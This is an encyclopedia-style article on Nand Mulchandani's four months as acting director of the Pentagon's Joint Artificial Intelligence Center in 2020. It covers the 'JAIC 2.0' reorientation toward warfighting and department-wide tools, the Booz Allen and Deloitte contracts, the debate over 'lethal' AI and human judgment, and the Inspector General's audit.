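# Nand Mulchandani's acting directorship of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the "JAIC 2.0" reorientation of 2020

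## The center and the plan that Mulchandani took over in June 2020

The US Department of Defense set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in June 2018 to speed the military's adoption of artificial intelligence. Nand Mulchandani, a former software executive and the center's chief technology officer, ran it as acting director from 1 June to 1 October 2020. He succeeded its first director, Air Force Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, and preceded its second, Marine Corps Lt. Gen. Michael Groen. During those four months the center made warfighting its first priority and expanded the tools and services it offered to the rest of the department. The reorganized center was called "JAIC 2.0", a name that first appeared under Shanahan in the spring of 2020. Mulchandani presented it to the press in July, and Groen gave it a new emphasis in November. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the center into a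 larger body, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

### Origin, customers and size

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of advisers from companies, universities and nonprofits, proposed such a center. In October 2016, according to GovAI's *JAIC*, the board recommended a centralized and well-resourced organization for applied research in AI. On 27 June 2018 the deputy secretary of defense, Patrick Shanahan (not the general), signed the founding memo. The memo, quoted in National Law Review's *Covington Artificial Intelligence Update* (2018), gave the center three jobs: delivering AI tools faster, spreading their effect across the department, and synchronizing the AI work already under way. The center's director reported to the chief information officer, Dana Deasy, whose office managed the Pentagon's networks and computing, rather than directly to the secretary of defense.

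The center worked for both the military services and the combatant commands. The services (the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force) recruit, train and equip forces, and they hold most of the money for buying technology. The combatant commands direct those forces in operations, by region or by function. A command may depend on a service's budget to get a tool it needs, so the center needed the support of both for its software to last.

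In Blank's paraphrase in *Teaching Technology, Innovation, and Modern War at Stanford, Part 4*, Shanahan recalled receiving a memo with orders to set up a center with no people, no money and no premises. The center had 4 government staff in June 2018 and 75 in spring 2020 (59 civilians and 16 military), according to its May 2020 briefing slides, JAIC's *Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Funding rose from $89 million in fiscal 2019 to $243 million by spring 2020, of which $184 million was for research and development.

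When Shanahan left, he gave much larger figures of 185 people and a $1.3 billion budget, according to C4ISRNET's *Interim director takes over Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* (2020). Contractors probably account for the difference in headcount, since he later told the Stanford class that the center had about 200 people including contractors. The $1.3 billion is harder to explain because he did not break it down. It is more than five times the figure on the slides and may cover several years.

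The center was tiny beside the organization it was supposed to change. The slides compared its $243 million with the department's $705 billion and 2.1 million people, so the center had about 0.03 percent of the money. Its future funding was not secure either. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) requested $208.8 million for the center's research and development in fiscal 2020 and projected only $34.1 million for each of the next four years, though such projections are often placeholders.

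### Limited authority

The center could not sign its own contracts. C4ISRNET reported that it usually bought through the General Services Administration, the government's general purchasing agency, or the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms. Even the $800 million order for warfighting support that Booz Allen Hamilton won in May 2020 went through the General Services Administration. That month Shanahan warned that without contracting authority the center would fall far behind within two years, according to FedScoop's *JAIC is working on new contract vehicles to buy AI*. Congress granted that authority in the defense act for fiscal 2021, after Mulchandani's term as acting director had ended.

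The center's problems went beyond contracts. In December 2019 the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, published *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment by Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues of how well the Pentagon was placed to use AI. They drew on 102 interviews, 59 of them inside the department, and concluded that the department had failed to give the center visibility, authority and resources, "making it exceedingly difficult for the JAIC to succeed".

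The center had neither directive nor budget authority, so it could not stop a service's AI project that conflicted with the department's strategy or redirect its funding. The founding memo required services and agencies to coordinate with the center on any AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year, but Tarraf and colleagues doubted that the center had any way to enforce this. The center could keep a catalogue of such projects, but that required some agreement on what counted as an AI project, and it was unclear whether the department had any.

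Meanwhile, the services were building their own AI organizations. The Army's strategy concentrated on AI for operations, and the Air Force's on data and infrastructure. The people RAND interviewed also disagreed about the center's role. Some saw it as a repository of good practice, and others as a specialist team for a few defined tasks, such as building a shared platform. Still others wanted it to report directly to the secretary or the deputy secretary. RAND thought the disagreement reflected the department's own indecision about the center's role, not only poor publicity.

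It offered two remedies. Congress could give the center legal power over AI budgets and personnel in the services. Failing that, the department could strengthen each service's own AI organization and form a council of their heads, which the center's director would chair but not control. Under either remedy, the center would need a five-year plan with measurable goals.

The RAND study calls for some caution because, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* (2019) pointed out, Shanahan had commissioned it and had an interest in hearing that his center needed more power. Its central finding still holds, because it concerns the center's formal powers rather than RAND's opinion of its work. In October 2019 Deputy Secretary David Norquist had named the center's director as the senior official for coordinating AI development, but Breaking Defense noted that even this only let him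 guide the services and not direct them.

### How a mission initiative made a product

The center organized its work into mission initiatives, project areas that each had a head and a set of products. One of the first was predictive maintenance, which uses equipment data to forecast failures and which the center began with Special Operations Command. Another was humanitarian assistance and disaster relief, which drew on lessons from Project Maven, Shanahan's earlier effort to analyze drone video with AI. FedScoop's *Military’s AI hub is ready to think about war* describes these as lower-risk and more public-friendly choices. They also suited the state of the technology, since RAND expected AI for office functions to work at scale soonest, AI that supports missions later, and AI for combat operations last.

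By early 2020 the center had a set procedure for turning requests into products, which Mulchandani explained that February in Defense One's *The Pentagon’s AI Shop Takes A Venture Capital Approach to Funding Tech* (2020). When a service or agency asked for help, a mission team identified the relevant data. A product manager, a role he imported from the software industry, then turned the customer's needs into features and oversaw the building. A vendor might get half a million dollars to prepare a small sample of data and show that an algorithm worked on it before the center paid for more. The customer had to plan from the start for the product's life outside the center, for example as a program with its own budget line.

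The May 2020 slides show the same procedure for the health initiative. A user's need or a piece of academic research enters as a lead. Staff check whether suitable data exist, whether AI could help, and what the result would be worth. If the lead passes these checks, it becomes a qualified opportunity, and staff write a document specifying what the product must do. The partner then commits in a signed agreement, the center finds a contract and money, and developers build and test the software. In the final stage, transition, the partner connects the product to its own systems, tests it in operations and adopts it.

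| Stage | What it produces | Health initiative, May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Leads | 25 |
| Ideation | Qualified opportunities | 10 |
| Assessment | Product requirements documents | 7 full, 3 "light" |
| Partnership | Signed agreements | 4 |
| Acquisition | Funded products | 7 |
| Development | Ready products (prototypes) | 2 |
| Transition | Products handed over | no number given |

The table shows that the initiative had two prototypes in the spring of 2020, and it gives no number for products in regular use. Dividing the 2 prototypes by the 25 leads would not give a success rate, because the counts were taken at one moment and nobody followed 25 leads from beginning to end. The counts also cannot describe a single group, since there are seven funded products and only four signed agreements.

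The planned health products included a dashboard to flag suicide risk, software to help pathologists read tissue samples through a microscope, a model for searching health records, and tools for treating the wounded at the point of injury. The center, which wanted to build these products, initially estimated that the health work could save the department $7.5 billion over its multiyear budget plan. At the time, the best of the products were prototypes.

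Project Salus was a faster example. The center began it in late March 2020 with the National Guard and Northern Command, the combatant command for North America, to predict where the pandemic would cause shortages of critical supplies. According to JAIC's account that May, the team combined many data sets and built a prototype dashboard to make these predictions. The work took two months from idea to prototype and used 40 models, according to VentureBeat's *The Pentagon's Joint AI Center wants to be like Silicon Valley* (2020). Mulchandani told VentureBeat that the first version, ready in about a week, looked "really, really half-baked" and puzzled the customers. He thought software should start this way and wanted to repeat the method elsewhere.

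### "JAIC 2.0" as of March 2020

The slides date "JAIC 2.0 – Realignment" to March 2020, almost three months before Mulchandani became acting director. The center said at the time that it had outgrown its start-up identity and needed a more efficient way to develop and deliver products.

The plan had six strands:

- **Missions:** find needs that several customers share, and build common solutions for them.
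- **Acquisition:** write contracts suited to AI, with terms on who holds the rights to data and intellectual property.
- **Policy:** keep the department consistent on ethics, rules and work with other countries.
- **Products:** build "AI platforms, not apps" that can move quickly into use.
- **Hiring:** recruit, keep and pay AI specialists according to the best current practice.
- **Education and training:** teach AI skills across the department at scale.

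The plan argued mainly for building platforms, on which many customers could run or build their own tools, instead of apps that each solve one customer's problem and leave the next to start again. With 75 government staff, the center could not write software for every unit that asked, so it wanted each deliverable to be "a repeatable product". The plan did not change the center's legal position. Services could still decline what the center made, and other agencies would have to sign the contracts described in the acquisition strand.

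Under this plan the center had six mission initiatives: joint warfighting operations, warfighter health, business process transformation, joint information warfare, joint logistics, and threat reduction and protection. The plan also included the Joint Common Foundation, a shared cloud platform for building AI. Warfighting was already on the list in May, and Shanahan announced on his last day at the Pentagon that the center was ready to take it up.

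### Mulchandani and the terms of his appointment

Mulchandani had spent about 25 years in the software business. He began at Sun Microsystems, where he designed compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. He then co-founded three companies and managed a fourth, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Nand Mulchandani* (2024). They sold security software and other infrastructure to businesses, and larger firms bought all of them. AIAA's *Nand Mulchandani* lists Oblix (bought by Oracle), Determina (VMware), OpenDNS (Cisco) and ScaleXtreme (Citrix). He stayed on at Citrix as a vice president and later earned a degree in public administration at Harvard. He joined the center in June 2019 as its first official chief technology officer, according to MeriTalk.

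It is unclear how much of the March plan was Mulchandani's, but there is good evidence that he shaped how the center worked. He was publicly explaining mission teams and product managers a month before the realignment. In *Technology, Innovation, and Modern War* (Blank 2020), he recalls finding a center that made one-off products, and takes credit for organizing the mission teams like a company's sales force, with colonels and Navy captains looking for recurring needs. Shanahan called him the most important hire of his time there.

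But other people also shaped the plan. Mulchandani traced the center's thinking about scale and repeatability to an off-site meeting of the whole staff, and the General Services Administration was helping to create the product manager roles. The ambition to build once and reuse widely predated his arrival. The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy had called for a common foundation with reusable tools, and the center's March 2019 budget request had promised processes it could repeat across projects. Shanahan, as director, had the final say inside the center until June. The sales-team model looks like Mulchandani's contribution, but the published accounts do not separate his contributions to the rest of the plan from Shanahan's.

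Defense Daily reported that Mulchandani would serve only until the Senate confirmed a permanent director of three-star rank, which the department expected later in the year, and would then return to his old post. Mulchandani, a civilian, could not stay on because the center had said that a three-star general must lead it, as FedScoop's *A new JAIC director is on the way* noted when President Trump nominated Groen in September. Groen took over on 1 October, according to his official biography, JAIC's *Lieutenant General Michael S. Groen*.

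Security Magazine's *Nand Mulchandani Assumes Role as Acting Director* carried the announcement of the handover, which covered the length of the term but did not list an acting director's powers. In practice, Mulchandani could run the staff, prioritize some products and speak for the center in public. He could not award a contract on the center's own authority or make a service spend money on AI, but neither could Shanahan. Unlike Shanahan, he was also limited by time. He could start work that would take years, but the next director would be free to change it.

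## Warfighting becomes the first priority

Mulchandani had been acting director for five weeks when he held his first Pentagon press briefing, on 8 July 2020. He told reporters that the center was now giving "special focus" to joint warfighting, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon AI center shifts focus to joint warfighting operations* (2020). He said that in fiscal 2020 the center was spending more on its warfighting initiative than on all its other mission initiatives combined.

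Mulchandani's comparison was imprecise and covered only mission initiatives. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Gains ‘Overwhelming Support’ From Tech Firms* (2020) quotes him as saying warfighting spending was "roughly greater" than the rest. The center also had other costs, such as its shared platform, so warfighting could have led the initiatives and still received less than half of the $243 million budget.

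The priority predated Mulchandani's appointment. In August 2019, Shanahan told reporters that the center's biggest project for fiscal 2020 would be "AI for maneuver and fires", Breaking Defense reported. ("Fires" is the military's word for artillery, missile and air attacks.) He had no money for it in fiscal 2019, and his staff were still defining the problem. That December, Deasy, the chief information officer, said that the center would begin its "first lethality project" the following year. Atherton (2020) reported in *Pentagon will start figuring out AI for lethality in 2021* that the center could not yet say whether the project would be a robot, a sensor system or logistics software.

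Mulchandani took over eight months into fiscal 2020, so most of the spending he described probably followed from decisions made under Shanahan. His own contribution in July was to explain the shift as a progression from easier work to harder. In an interview that autumn, quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Nand Mulchandani on JAIC’s Joint Warfighting Mission Initiative*, he called predictive maintenance and disaster relief "starter AI projects" whose algorithms "were not that hard", and he considered joint warfighting the hardest problem in the department.

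### The Booz Allen Hamilton order

The center's largest commitment to warfighting was the five-year, $800 million order with Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm. Mulchandani inherited the order from Shanahan, who was still director when the contracting agency announced the award on 18 May 2020. The contract database HigherGov gives 8 May as the start date. Some press accounts date the award to June, probably because Booz Allen Hamilton (2020) published its own announcement on 10 June.

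The contract covered most of the work needed to turn military data into usable software. According to the General Services Administration's announcement (GSA, 2020), the tasks included labeling and preparing data, building AI products, and moving those products into programs that forces already used. As lead integrator, Booz Allen had to find other companies' technology and make it work together, as well as build its own. Six firms had bid. The government agreed to reimburse Booz Allen's costs and pay a fee based on its performance.

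The $800 million was a ceiling. Spread evenly, it came to $160 million a year, about two-thirds of the center's annual budget. Mulchandani acknowledged on 8 July that the order exceeded the center's budget for the next few years and said that the center would not spend all of it. Deasy later gave higher budget figures. According to *Delivering AI to Warfighters Is Strategic Imperative* (Vergun, 2020), he put the fiscal 2020 budget at $268 million, the amount the center had originally requested, and planned spending at about $1.6 billion over the next few years. Even then, the full order would have taken half of the $1.6 billion.

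Mulchandani was right about the total. By late April 2025, two weeks before the order expired, the government had committed $443.2 million to it, according to HigherGov. That is about 55 percent of the ceiling and an average of $89 million a year. By then, the center's successor was managing the order.

### What the center meant to add to JADC2

Most of the warfighting work was supposed to fit into Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a Government Accountability Office study, explains the problem JADC2 was meant to solve. Information reaches a military operations center through many separate systems and screens. Analysts read it on one screen and type it into another system by hand, a routine known as "swivel chair" analysis. The systems often use different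 formats or carry different levels of classification, and the Pentagon had usually bought each weapon for its individual performance, with less attention to whether it could exchange data with others.

Mulchandani described JADC2 as a collection of platforms "woven together", with the center building the AI on top. The department could not buy JADC2 as a product. According to Nextgov's *JADC2 tops Pentagon’s artificial intelligence efforts*, building the AI involved working out how to supply data, train models and deploy them across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.

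In September he said more specifically that the center wanted to connect intelligence-gathering systems to those that carry out operations, so that a commander could see a situation and act on it through one chain of software. The center was "heavily" involved in the Advanced Battle Management System, which had just undergone a major test and was the Air Force's main contribution to JADC2, according to SDQuebec's *How does the Pentagon’s AI center plan to give the military* (2020). Deasy announced that the center was also developing an "operations cognitive assistant", which would use predictions from data to help front-line commanders decide faster. In the center's usage, a cognitive assistant sorts and summarizes information for a human operator, who makes the decision.

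All of this depended on data that the services controlled. Deasy said that JADC2 would require them to share it in new ways, and that when exercises went wrong, people wrote "data" on the whiteboard afterwards. The center could build a model to combine Army and Air Force information, but it had no authority to make either service provide it.

### The fire support assistant

Mulchandani described the Fire Support Cognitive Assistant in more detail than any other product. The center was developing it with the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab, which experiments with new equipment and tactics, and PEO C3T, the Army office that buys communications systems for units in the field.

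Troops who need artillery or air support send requests to a command post, where staff match weapons to targets. The staff follow the requests on computers but still do the coordinating themselves. Mulchandani said that anyone looking over an operator's shoulder would see 10 to 15 chat windows all moving at once. The assistant would use natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with ordinary written text, to condense and structure these messages and highlight the most important. The operator would then decide what to do.

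Work on the problem had begun under Shanahan. In August 2019 he said a team had just gained access to tens of thousands of records of real calls for fire from Iraq and Afghanistan, which it could use to train software. He wanted to shorten a coordination process that he thought would be far too slow against an equally capable enemy.

The JAIC had practical reasons to start with text. Project Maven, the drone-video project that Shanahan had led, relied on software that recognizes objects in images, and Mulchandani thought this technology was not yet ready for large-scale use. Language software was improving quickly, partly because online advertisers had invested heavily in it. Military procedures also suited automation because the services had already documented them in detail and trained people to follow them the same way every time.

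In July Mulchandani played down the novelty of the work, saying "there's nothing magic that we're really doing here" beyond applying AI to existing processes. By October he was describing a larger ambition. *Nand Mulchandani on JAIC’s Acquisition Approach, Joint Warfighting Initiative* (Edwards, 2020) quotes him saying that the initiative should also "completely transform the way we go to war". The fire support assistant fits the July description much better, since it would speed up one step in a procedure and leave the rest unchanged.

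### The dispute over "lethal" AI

At the July briefing, a reporter asked about Shanahan's statement, made shortly before he retired, that the military was about to field-test its first "lethal" AI. According to FedScoop, Shanahan said on his last day that the center's products would be part of the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, and that testing them would therefore be paramount.

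Mulchandani replied that many of the center's products would go into weapon systems but that "none of them right now" would be autonomous weapons. One warfighting project, probably the flagship, was about to enter testing, but he would not name it. He called it "tactical edge" AI, meaning AI for units in the field rather than a distant headquarters, and said human operators would have full control.

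Breaking Defense used the fire support assistant to illustrate his answer, and concluded that it was "lethal" only in the Pentagon's loose sense of making forces more effective in combat. The assistant, which sorts chat messages, was among the milder examples Mulchandani could have chosen, because the center had other projects that were more directly lethal. Three weeks earlier, officials had said that the center was studying how to aim a laser at the spot on an enemy vehicle where it would do the most damage, according to C4ISRNET's *Artificial intelligence systems need checks and balances throughout development* (2020). That project may or may not have been the unnamed flagship.

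"We're still governed by 3000.09," he also said, in the fuller quotation in VentureBeat's *The Pentagon’s AI director talks killer robots, facial recognition, and China*. That Pentagon directive, first issued in 2012, treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review some of them before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, keeping the human-judgment standard and the review and adding no ban.

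Mulchandani's answer was therefore accurate but narrow. An assistant that summarizes messages does not select or attack anything, so it would not trigger the special review by itself, however much it influenced an attack. He also said only "right now", which left the center free to work on autonomous weapons later.

The limits on such weapons are still disputed. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin announced a bill that would require a human to decide when and how to launch autonomous weapons, according to Good Morning America. Earlier that year, the AI company Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its tools for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Defense One (2026) reports that the department responded by designating the company a supply chain risk.

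The department's ethical principles covered more than the directive because they applied to all military AI, including software that only advises. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the five principles in February 2020: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off. Greg Allen, the center's chief of strategy and communications, said this would take a mixture of measures, from initial design through combat use.

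The center was already writing the principles into its contracts, including the Booz Allen order, although Breaking Defense noted that they were not yet legally binding. It had an ethics team led by a professional ethicist and a separate team that tested whether software worked as intended. Shanahan had also begun a trial of "responsible AI champions", who were to make sure product teams raised ethical questions. The effect of the contract language would depend on its wording, since a contractor can promise "reliable" software without agreeing to any particular error rate.

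### Whether a human decision is enough

Critics of military AI object that a person can make the final decision and still have little control over it. An operator who reads a condensed list of messages relies on the software to put the right ones at the top. If the software leaves out a warning that civilians are near a target, the operator may approve an attack they would have rejected after reading all the messages.

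Toh and Ayoub (2026) make a similar argument about software that proposes targets in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice. They write that operators should check each proposal independently but in practice may become too willing to defer to it. Errors could then lead to attacks on civilians even with humans in the loop. In June 2020, Heather Roff, an analyst at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab, had raised the more practical concern that the military needed training, tactics and policies that made clear where the human decision maker was in the process.

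Mulchandani replied that with a cognitive assistant "there's still a human sitting in front of a screen". This addresses the fear that a machine will fire by itself, but not the objection about filtering, which applies when a human is present.

Shanahan had offered a better reply in 2019. He argued that people make mistakes in combat and that AI might reduce civilian deaths and attacks on friendly forces, though it would not eliminate them. An operator with 15 chat windows open is surely missing messages already, so the assistant should be judged by whether the operator misses fewer important messages with it than without it, and notices when it is wrong.

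Tests could settle that for a particular product. Shanahan himself warned that most AI remained vulnerable to junk data from an enemy, so the tests would have to include deliberate interference. He wanted the center to become the "gold standard" for testing AI. The public accounts of the fire support assistant give no error rates or comparison with unaided operators, so they cannot show whether his argument held for it.

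### What became of the work

It is unclear whether any unit used the fire support assistant in operations. The Army is still working on the same problem. In October 2025 its leaders said AI to help aim artillery and missiles was nowhere near what they needed, according to Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* (2025). The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes prototypes meant to speed up fires and reduce the mental burden on soldiers, which is close to what the center attempted in 2020.

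Elsewhere, AI decision-support tools have improved the fires process at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. CSET proposes using similar tools for other work, such as resupplying artillery units with ammunition.

JADC2 has moved slowly. The department added allied countries to the plan in 2023, renamed it Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, and requested more than $1.4 billion for it in fiscal 2025. In April 2025 GAO found that the department still had no framework to guide its investments or measure progress, six years after setting out the goals. The services and other organizations were building their own data systems largely in isolation, and operations centers still relied mostly on staff to move information between systems by hand. Excessive classification was a serious obstacle to sharing data, but the officials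 GAO interviewed knew of nobody working on a solution. The effort's leaders said that such problems were outside their responsibilities.

The Maven Smart System, the software now central to the effort, came out of Project Maven. According to Toh and Ayoub, it gives users access to many of the military's data sources and to tools for analyzing them, and the Army has used it to help choose targets. The department plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on it through 2029.

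## From building projects to equipping the services and commands

While the warfighting teams worked on a few products, the center also tried to help the rest of the department build its own. The center was too small to build everything itself, so the spring plan had favored platforms over apps. In a late 2021 interview with Army Sustainment, the Army's logistics magazine, Mulchandani recalled that he and Shanahan had drawn up a slide with a business model for a center that small. He argued that a start-up has to identify what limits it and then choose work that multiplies its effort. Shared data, software and contracts could multiply the center's effort because other offices could use them without borrowing its engineers.

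### The Joint Common Foundation

JAIC's biggest offering was the Joint Common Foundation (JCF), the shared cloud platform from the spring plan. Without it, each project had to assemble its own software and training data, the results were often incompatible, and smaller offices could not afford to start. In August 2019 Shanahan said he wanted the platform to draw people away from the "bespoke solutions" of research labs, according to Breaking Defense's *Deloitte Wins $106M JAIC Contract To Build AI Toolkit* (2020). He imagined someone on a battlefield in Afghanistan using it to build an app on the spot.

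The department announced on 12 August 2020 that Deloitte Consulting would build the platform, according to C4ISRNET's *Deloitte wins 106 million contract with the Pentagon's AI hub* (2020). Deloitte beat three other bidders. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs Pentagon networks, had to award the contract on the center's behalf. The first year was worth $31 million, and three optional years could bring the total to a maximum of $106.4 million by August 2024. The $800 million for warfighting was also a maximum.

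JAIC (2020) announced that an authorized developer in a service or command would have a secure virtual workspace with commercial and open-source tools, a help desk, and access to data, code and trained models that other teams had shared. Deloitte would also take the platform through the department's security reviews. Military software needs an "authority to operate", a formal security approval, before it can run on a department network. Mulchandani wanted the center to lead the effort to speed up these approvals, according to *JAIC's Nand Mulchandani on DoD AI Hub's Long-Term Mission Goals* (Rivers, 2020).

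The main obstacle was the cloud that the platform would run on. The Pentagon's default choice for such projects was the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a $10 billion cloud contract that it had awarded to Microsoft and that Amazon was contesting in court. Shanahan blamed JEDI's problems for the platform's delay, and the center went ahead on other clouds, including the Air Force's Cloud One. In September Mulchandani said that the JCF would run on several clouds and that he did not envision "a monolithic central system", according to Tritten's *Military Cloud for Creating Artificial Intelligence Takes Shape*. This precaution proved sensible when the Pentagon canceled JEDI in July 2021.

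Munoz (2020) reported that the platform was still an early prototype on 10 September, open only to internal customers. The center's mission initiatives were moving their work onto it. Donald Bitner, the platform's head of strategy and infrastructure, had said in August that he hoped to have it fully working for unclassified data within a year. The platform was probably still serving only the center's own teams when Mulchandani's term ended three weeks after the September briefing.

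### Contracts, testing and training

Services that wanted to buy AI faced purchasing rules poorly suited to it, partly because machine learning systems keep changing after delivery. Cornillie's *DOD Joint A.I. Center Launches Innovation Strategy* describes a new way of buying that center officials presented at a symposium on 9 and 10 September. A nonprofit would run a consortium of companies, research institutes and defense agencies. The Pentagon would pay the members for prototypes through "other transaction agreements", which are faster than ordinary contracts for some kinds of research and development.

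An online portal called Tradewind would show companies what the department wanted and automate parts of contracting. The center asked for something as easy to follow as the tax-filing software TurboTax. Think tanks, venture capital firms and similar organizations would advise suppliers but not make AI.

The Pentagon already used this kind of agreement heavily. Its yearly spending on such agreements grew more than fivefold between fiscal 2016 and fiscal 2019, to over $7.6 billion, according to Cornillie, and about 64 percent of the money went through consortia. But the center's own scheme was still mostly a plan. The center began looking for a nonprofit in late August and for a company to build the portal on 25 September, six days before Mulchandani returned to his old post. It still lacked the authority to award the agreements itself.

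Testing was further along for the center's own work. Jane Pinelis ran a team that tested its products, and in April 2020 officials began arranging contracts with small businesses to test the performance and security of software that the center and its partners had developed. Services working independently could expect less help. By November the center was promising them a guide to good testing practice through the JCF, but they would still have to find their own testers.

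The center had barely begun to train others. The spring plan had included teaching AI skills across the department. In November Groen suggested that the JCF could also keep a common record of courses and certificates, so that a commander could look up a new arrival's skills. He expected the center to start offering services in 2021, according to C4ISRNET.

### Data and plumbing

Much of the center's work was preparing data before AI could be used. Mulchandani joked on 10 September that the center sometimes became the "joint data and plumbing center", according to Breaking Defense's *China Is Not Ahead Of US On AI*. Col. Brad Boyd, who led the warfighting initiative, said at the same briefing that the military constantly generated data but did not collect or organize it. He expected the "unsexy stuff" of moving and preparing data to determine how useful AI would be in war.

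Predictive maintenance projects, for example, involved preparing data as well as writing prediction software. When the center worked with the 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment on predicting engine failures, someone first had to download the data from hard drives. On other maintenance projects, the records included handwritten descriptions that varied from one writer to the next, and the center built an algorithm just to interpret them. Mulchandani told Army Sustainment that the prediction software was the easier part.

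The center could offer a service some help with this. It was arranging contracts for data engineers to prepare its own data sets to run on several clouds, and Pinelis said it was working with companies and universities to automate labeling, which people otherwise do by hand. Ownership was a harder problem, because in some cases the Army did not own the data its equipment produced. The department would have to settle ownership while it was still buying the equipment.

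### The Inspector General's audit

To equip the department, the center also had to know what AI projects the rest of the department had under way. The DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that it did not know this (*Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data*, 29 June 2020). In April 2019 the auditors asked 23 parts of the department for their AI projects and compared the answers with a list that the Pentagon's cost-analysis office had started a year earlier. The older list included projects that had already ended.

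People also disagreed about which projects counted as AI. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, a technical manager classed a missile project as AI, but the project's manager said it was not, because the missiles followed predefined formations. The lack of a reliable list of projects made duplication likely. The auditors found that the Marine Corps was developing software to identify marines at risk of suicide while the Army was using data analytics for suicide prevention, and suggested that the two work together. The center's health initiative was also planning a suicide-risk dashboard.

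The auditors concluded that the center had taken "few steps" toward a governance framework, meaning common standards and a way to set AI priorities across the department. The center had missed a March 2020 deadline for the framework. Officials replied that they had lacked the authority to coordinate AI work until October 2019 and had concentrated on hiring, mission initiatives and ethical principles. This explains only part of the delay, because Deasy had said in May 2019 that the center would develop the framework.

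The auditors also found that the center had taken no steps toward a central repository for data and tools. This is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's statement in August 2019 that his staff were assembling "Version 0.5" of the JCF, though the auditors may not have counted an early development platform as a repository for the department.

Deasy, answering for the center, said that the JCF would be the repository, that the center's Missions Directorate would work with users early and often, and that a twice-yearly review would track projects. He resisted writing a new definition of AI, citing RAND's doubts that a single definition would help. The Inspector General left the recommendation for a definition unresolved, along with one for a guide to classifying AI data. The Inspector General also would not close the repository recommendation until the JCF was running.

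The audit describes the center as of March 2020, so it is better evidence of what Mulchandani inherited than of how he performed. The auditors also checked computer security at four defense organizations and two contractors working on AI and found weaknesses at all six, such as poor passwords and unmonitored user activity. These findings mattered for his plans because they gave anyone with sensitive data a reason to hesitate before sharing it.

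### Finding customers

In a webinar that August, Mulchandani compared the center to a company selling infrastructure to large organizations, with the combatant commands as its customers. He called the arrangement "a little haphazard today" but said it was getting much better. One improvement was putting people who knew the customers' work in charge of the initiatives. A Navy surgeon led the health work, and Boyd had commanded an infantry company in Iraq.

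At the September symposium, he asked employees across the department to start AI projects, much as Americans had grown food in "victory gardens" to help the war effort during the Second World War. Lopez (2020), in *Defense Department Official Says 'Victory Garden' Approach Could Aid AI Effort*, lists the steps: employees would learn about AI, look for tasks in their own offices that it could improve, organize their data, start a project and share what they learned.

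Mulchandani made the appeal because the center was small and, as he said, could not do the job alone. But he was asking for volunteers, and most of the help he promised them was not ready. Anyone who started a project that month would probably have had to find their own computing, because the JCF was not yet open to outsiders. A rush of small projects would also have worsened the problem the Inspector General had identified, unless the center had a way to keep track of them.

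The center did have satisfied customers. Special Operations Command was using the center's software to predict engine failures, and Northern Command was using it to anticipate supply problems, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Community Growing, Transitioning* (2020). But the center had made these products for particular users, so they were successes of the older model.

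### Groen's version of JAIC 2.0

Groen gave his account of the change on 6 November, five weeks after taking over, at an event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In "JAIC 1.0", he said, "we built technologies and then tried to find a market for them". JAIC 2.0 would start from users' problems and direct the center's technology toward them, an approach he called "problem-pull". He wanted the center's main contribution to be "broad enablement", or helping others build.

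Groen repeated the case to Pentagon reporters on 24 November. The center had developed more than 30 AI products, according to Federal News Network, but he had concluded that this was "not transformational enough". Lopez (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Enablers Seek Out Problems to Solve*, reports his argument that delivering one use at a time would never change the whole department.

His alternative began with "flyaway teams", which would visit offices and help them understand their data and what they had to change before using AI. Some offices might then reuse training data or an algorithm from another program, while others would need something new. Defense Daily reported Groen as saying that the center might build it for them if its budget were unlimited, but that with a limited budget it would sometimes do better to introduce them to a contractor who had solved a similar problem. The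 JCF would mainly help "disadvantaged users", those without data scientists or infrastructure of their own.

| | Spring plan, March–May | Mulchandani, July–September | Groen, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Needs that several customers share | Customers' needs, plus an appeal to every office to find its own uses | Problems that the center's teams go out and look for |
| Products | Repeatable platforms instead of single apps | Tools for the whole department, including battlefield AI | Still made, but secondary to helping others build |
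| JCF | In the plan, with bidding under way | Contract awarded, prototype in internal use | Initial version due in 2021 |
| Warfighting | One of six mission initiatives | First priority | First priority |

JAIC 2.0 predates Groen, although FedScoop's *2020 in review* (2020) says it "was born" with him. The center's May slides date it to March, and the name was already in the headline of Defense Daily's *DoD's Acting AI Director Details Refined Business Model, Priorities For 'JAIC 2.0'*, a report on Mulchandani's July briefing. In that briefing, Mulchandani also combined the two main elements of JAIC 2.0, tools for the whole Pentagon and priority for warfighting.

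Some changes that reporters credited to Groen also predated him. *JAIC director* (Doubleday, 2020) said he was creating a new "missions directorate", but the May slides already showed a missions branch with staff assigned to engagement, and Deasy had used the name "Missions Directorate" in his reply to the auditors. Groen may have reorganized the existing directorate.

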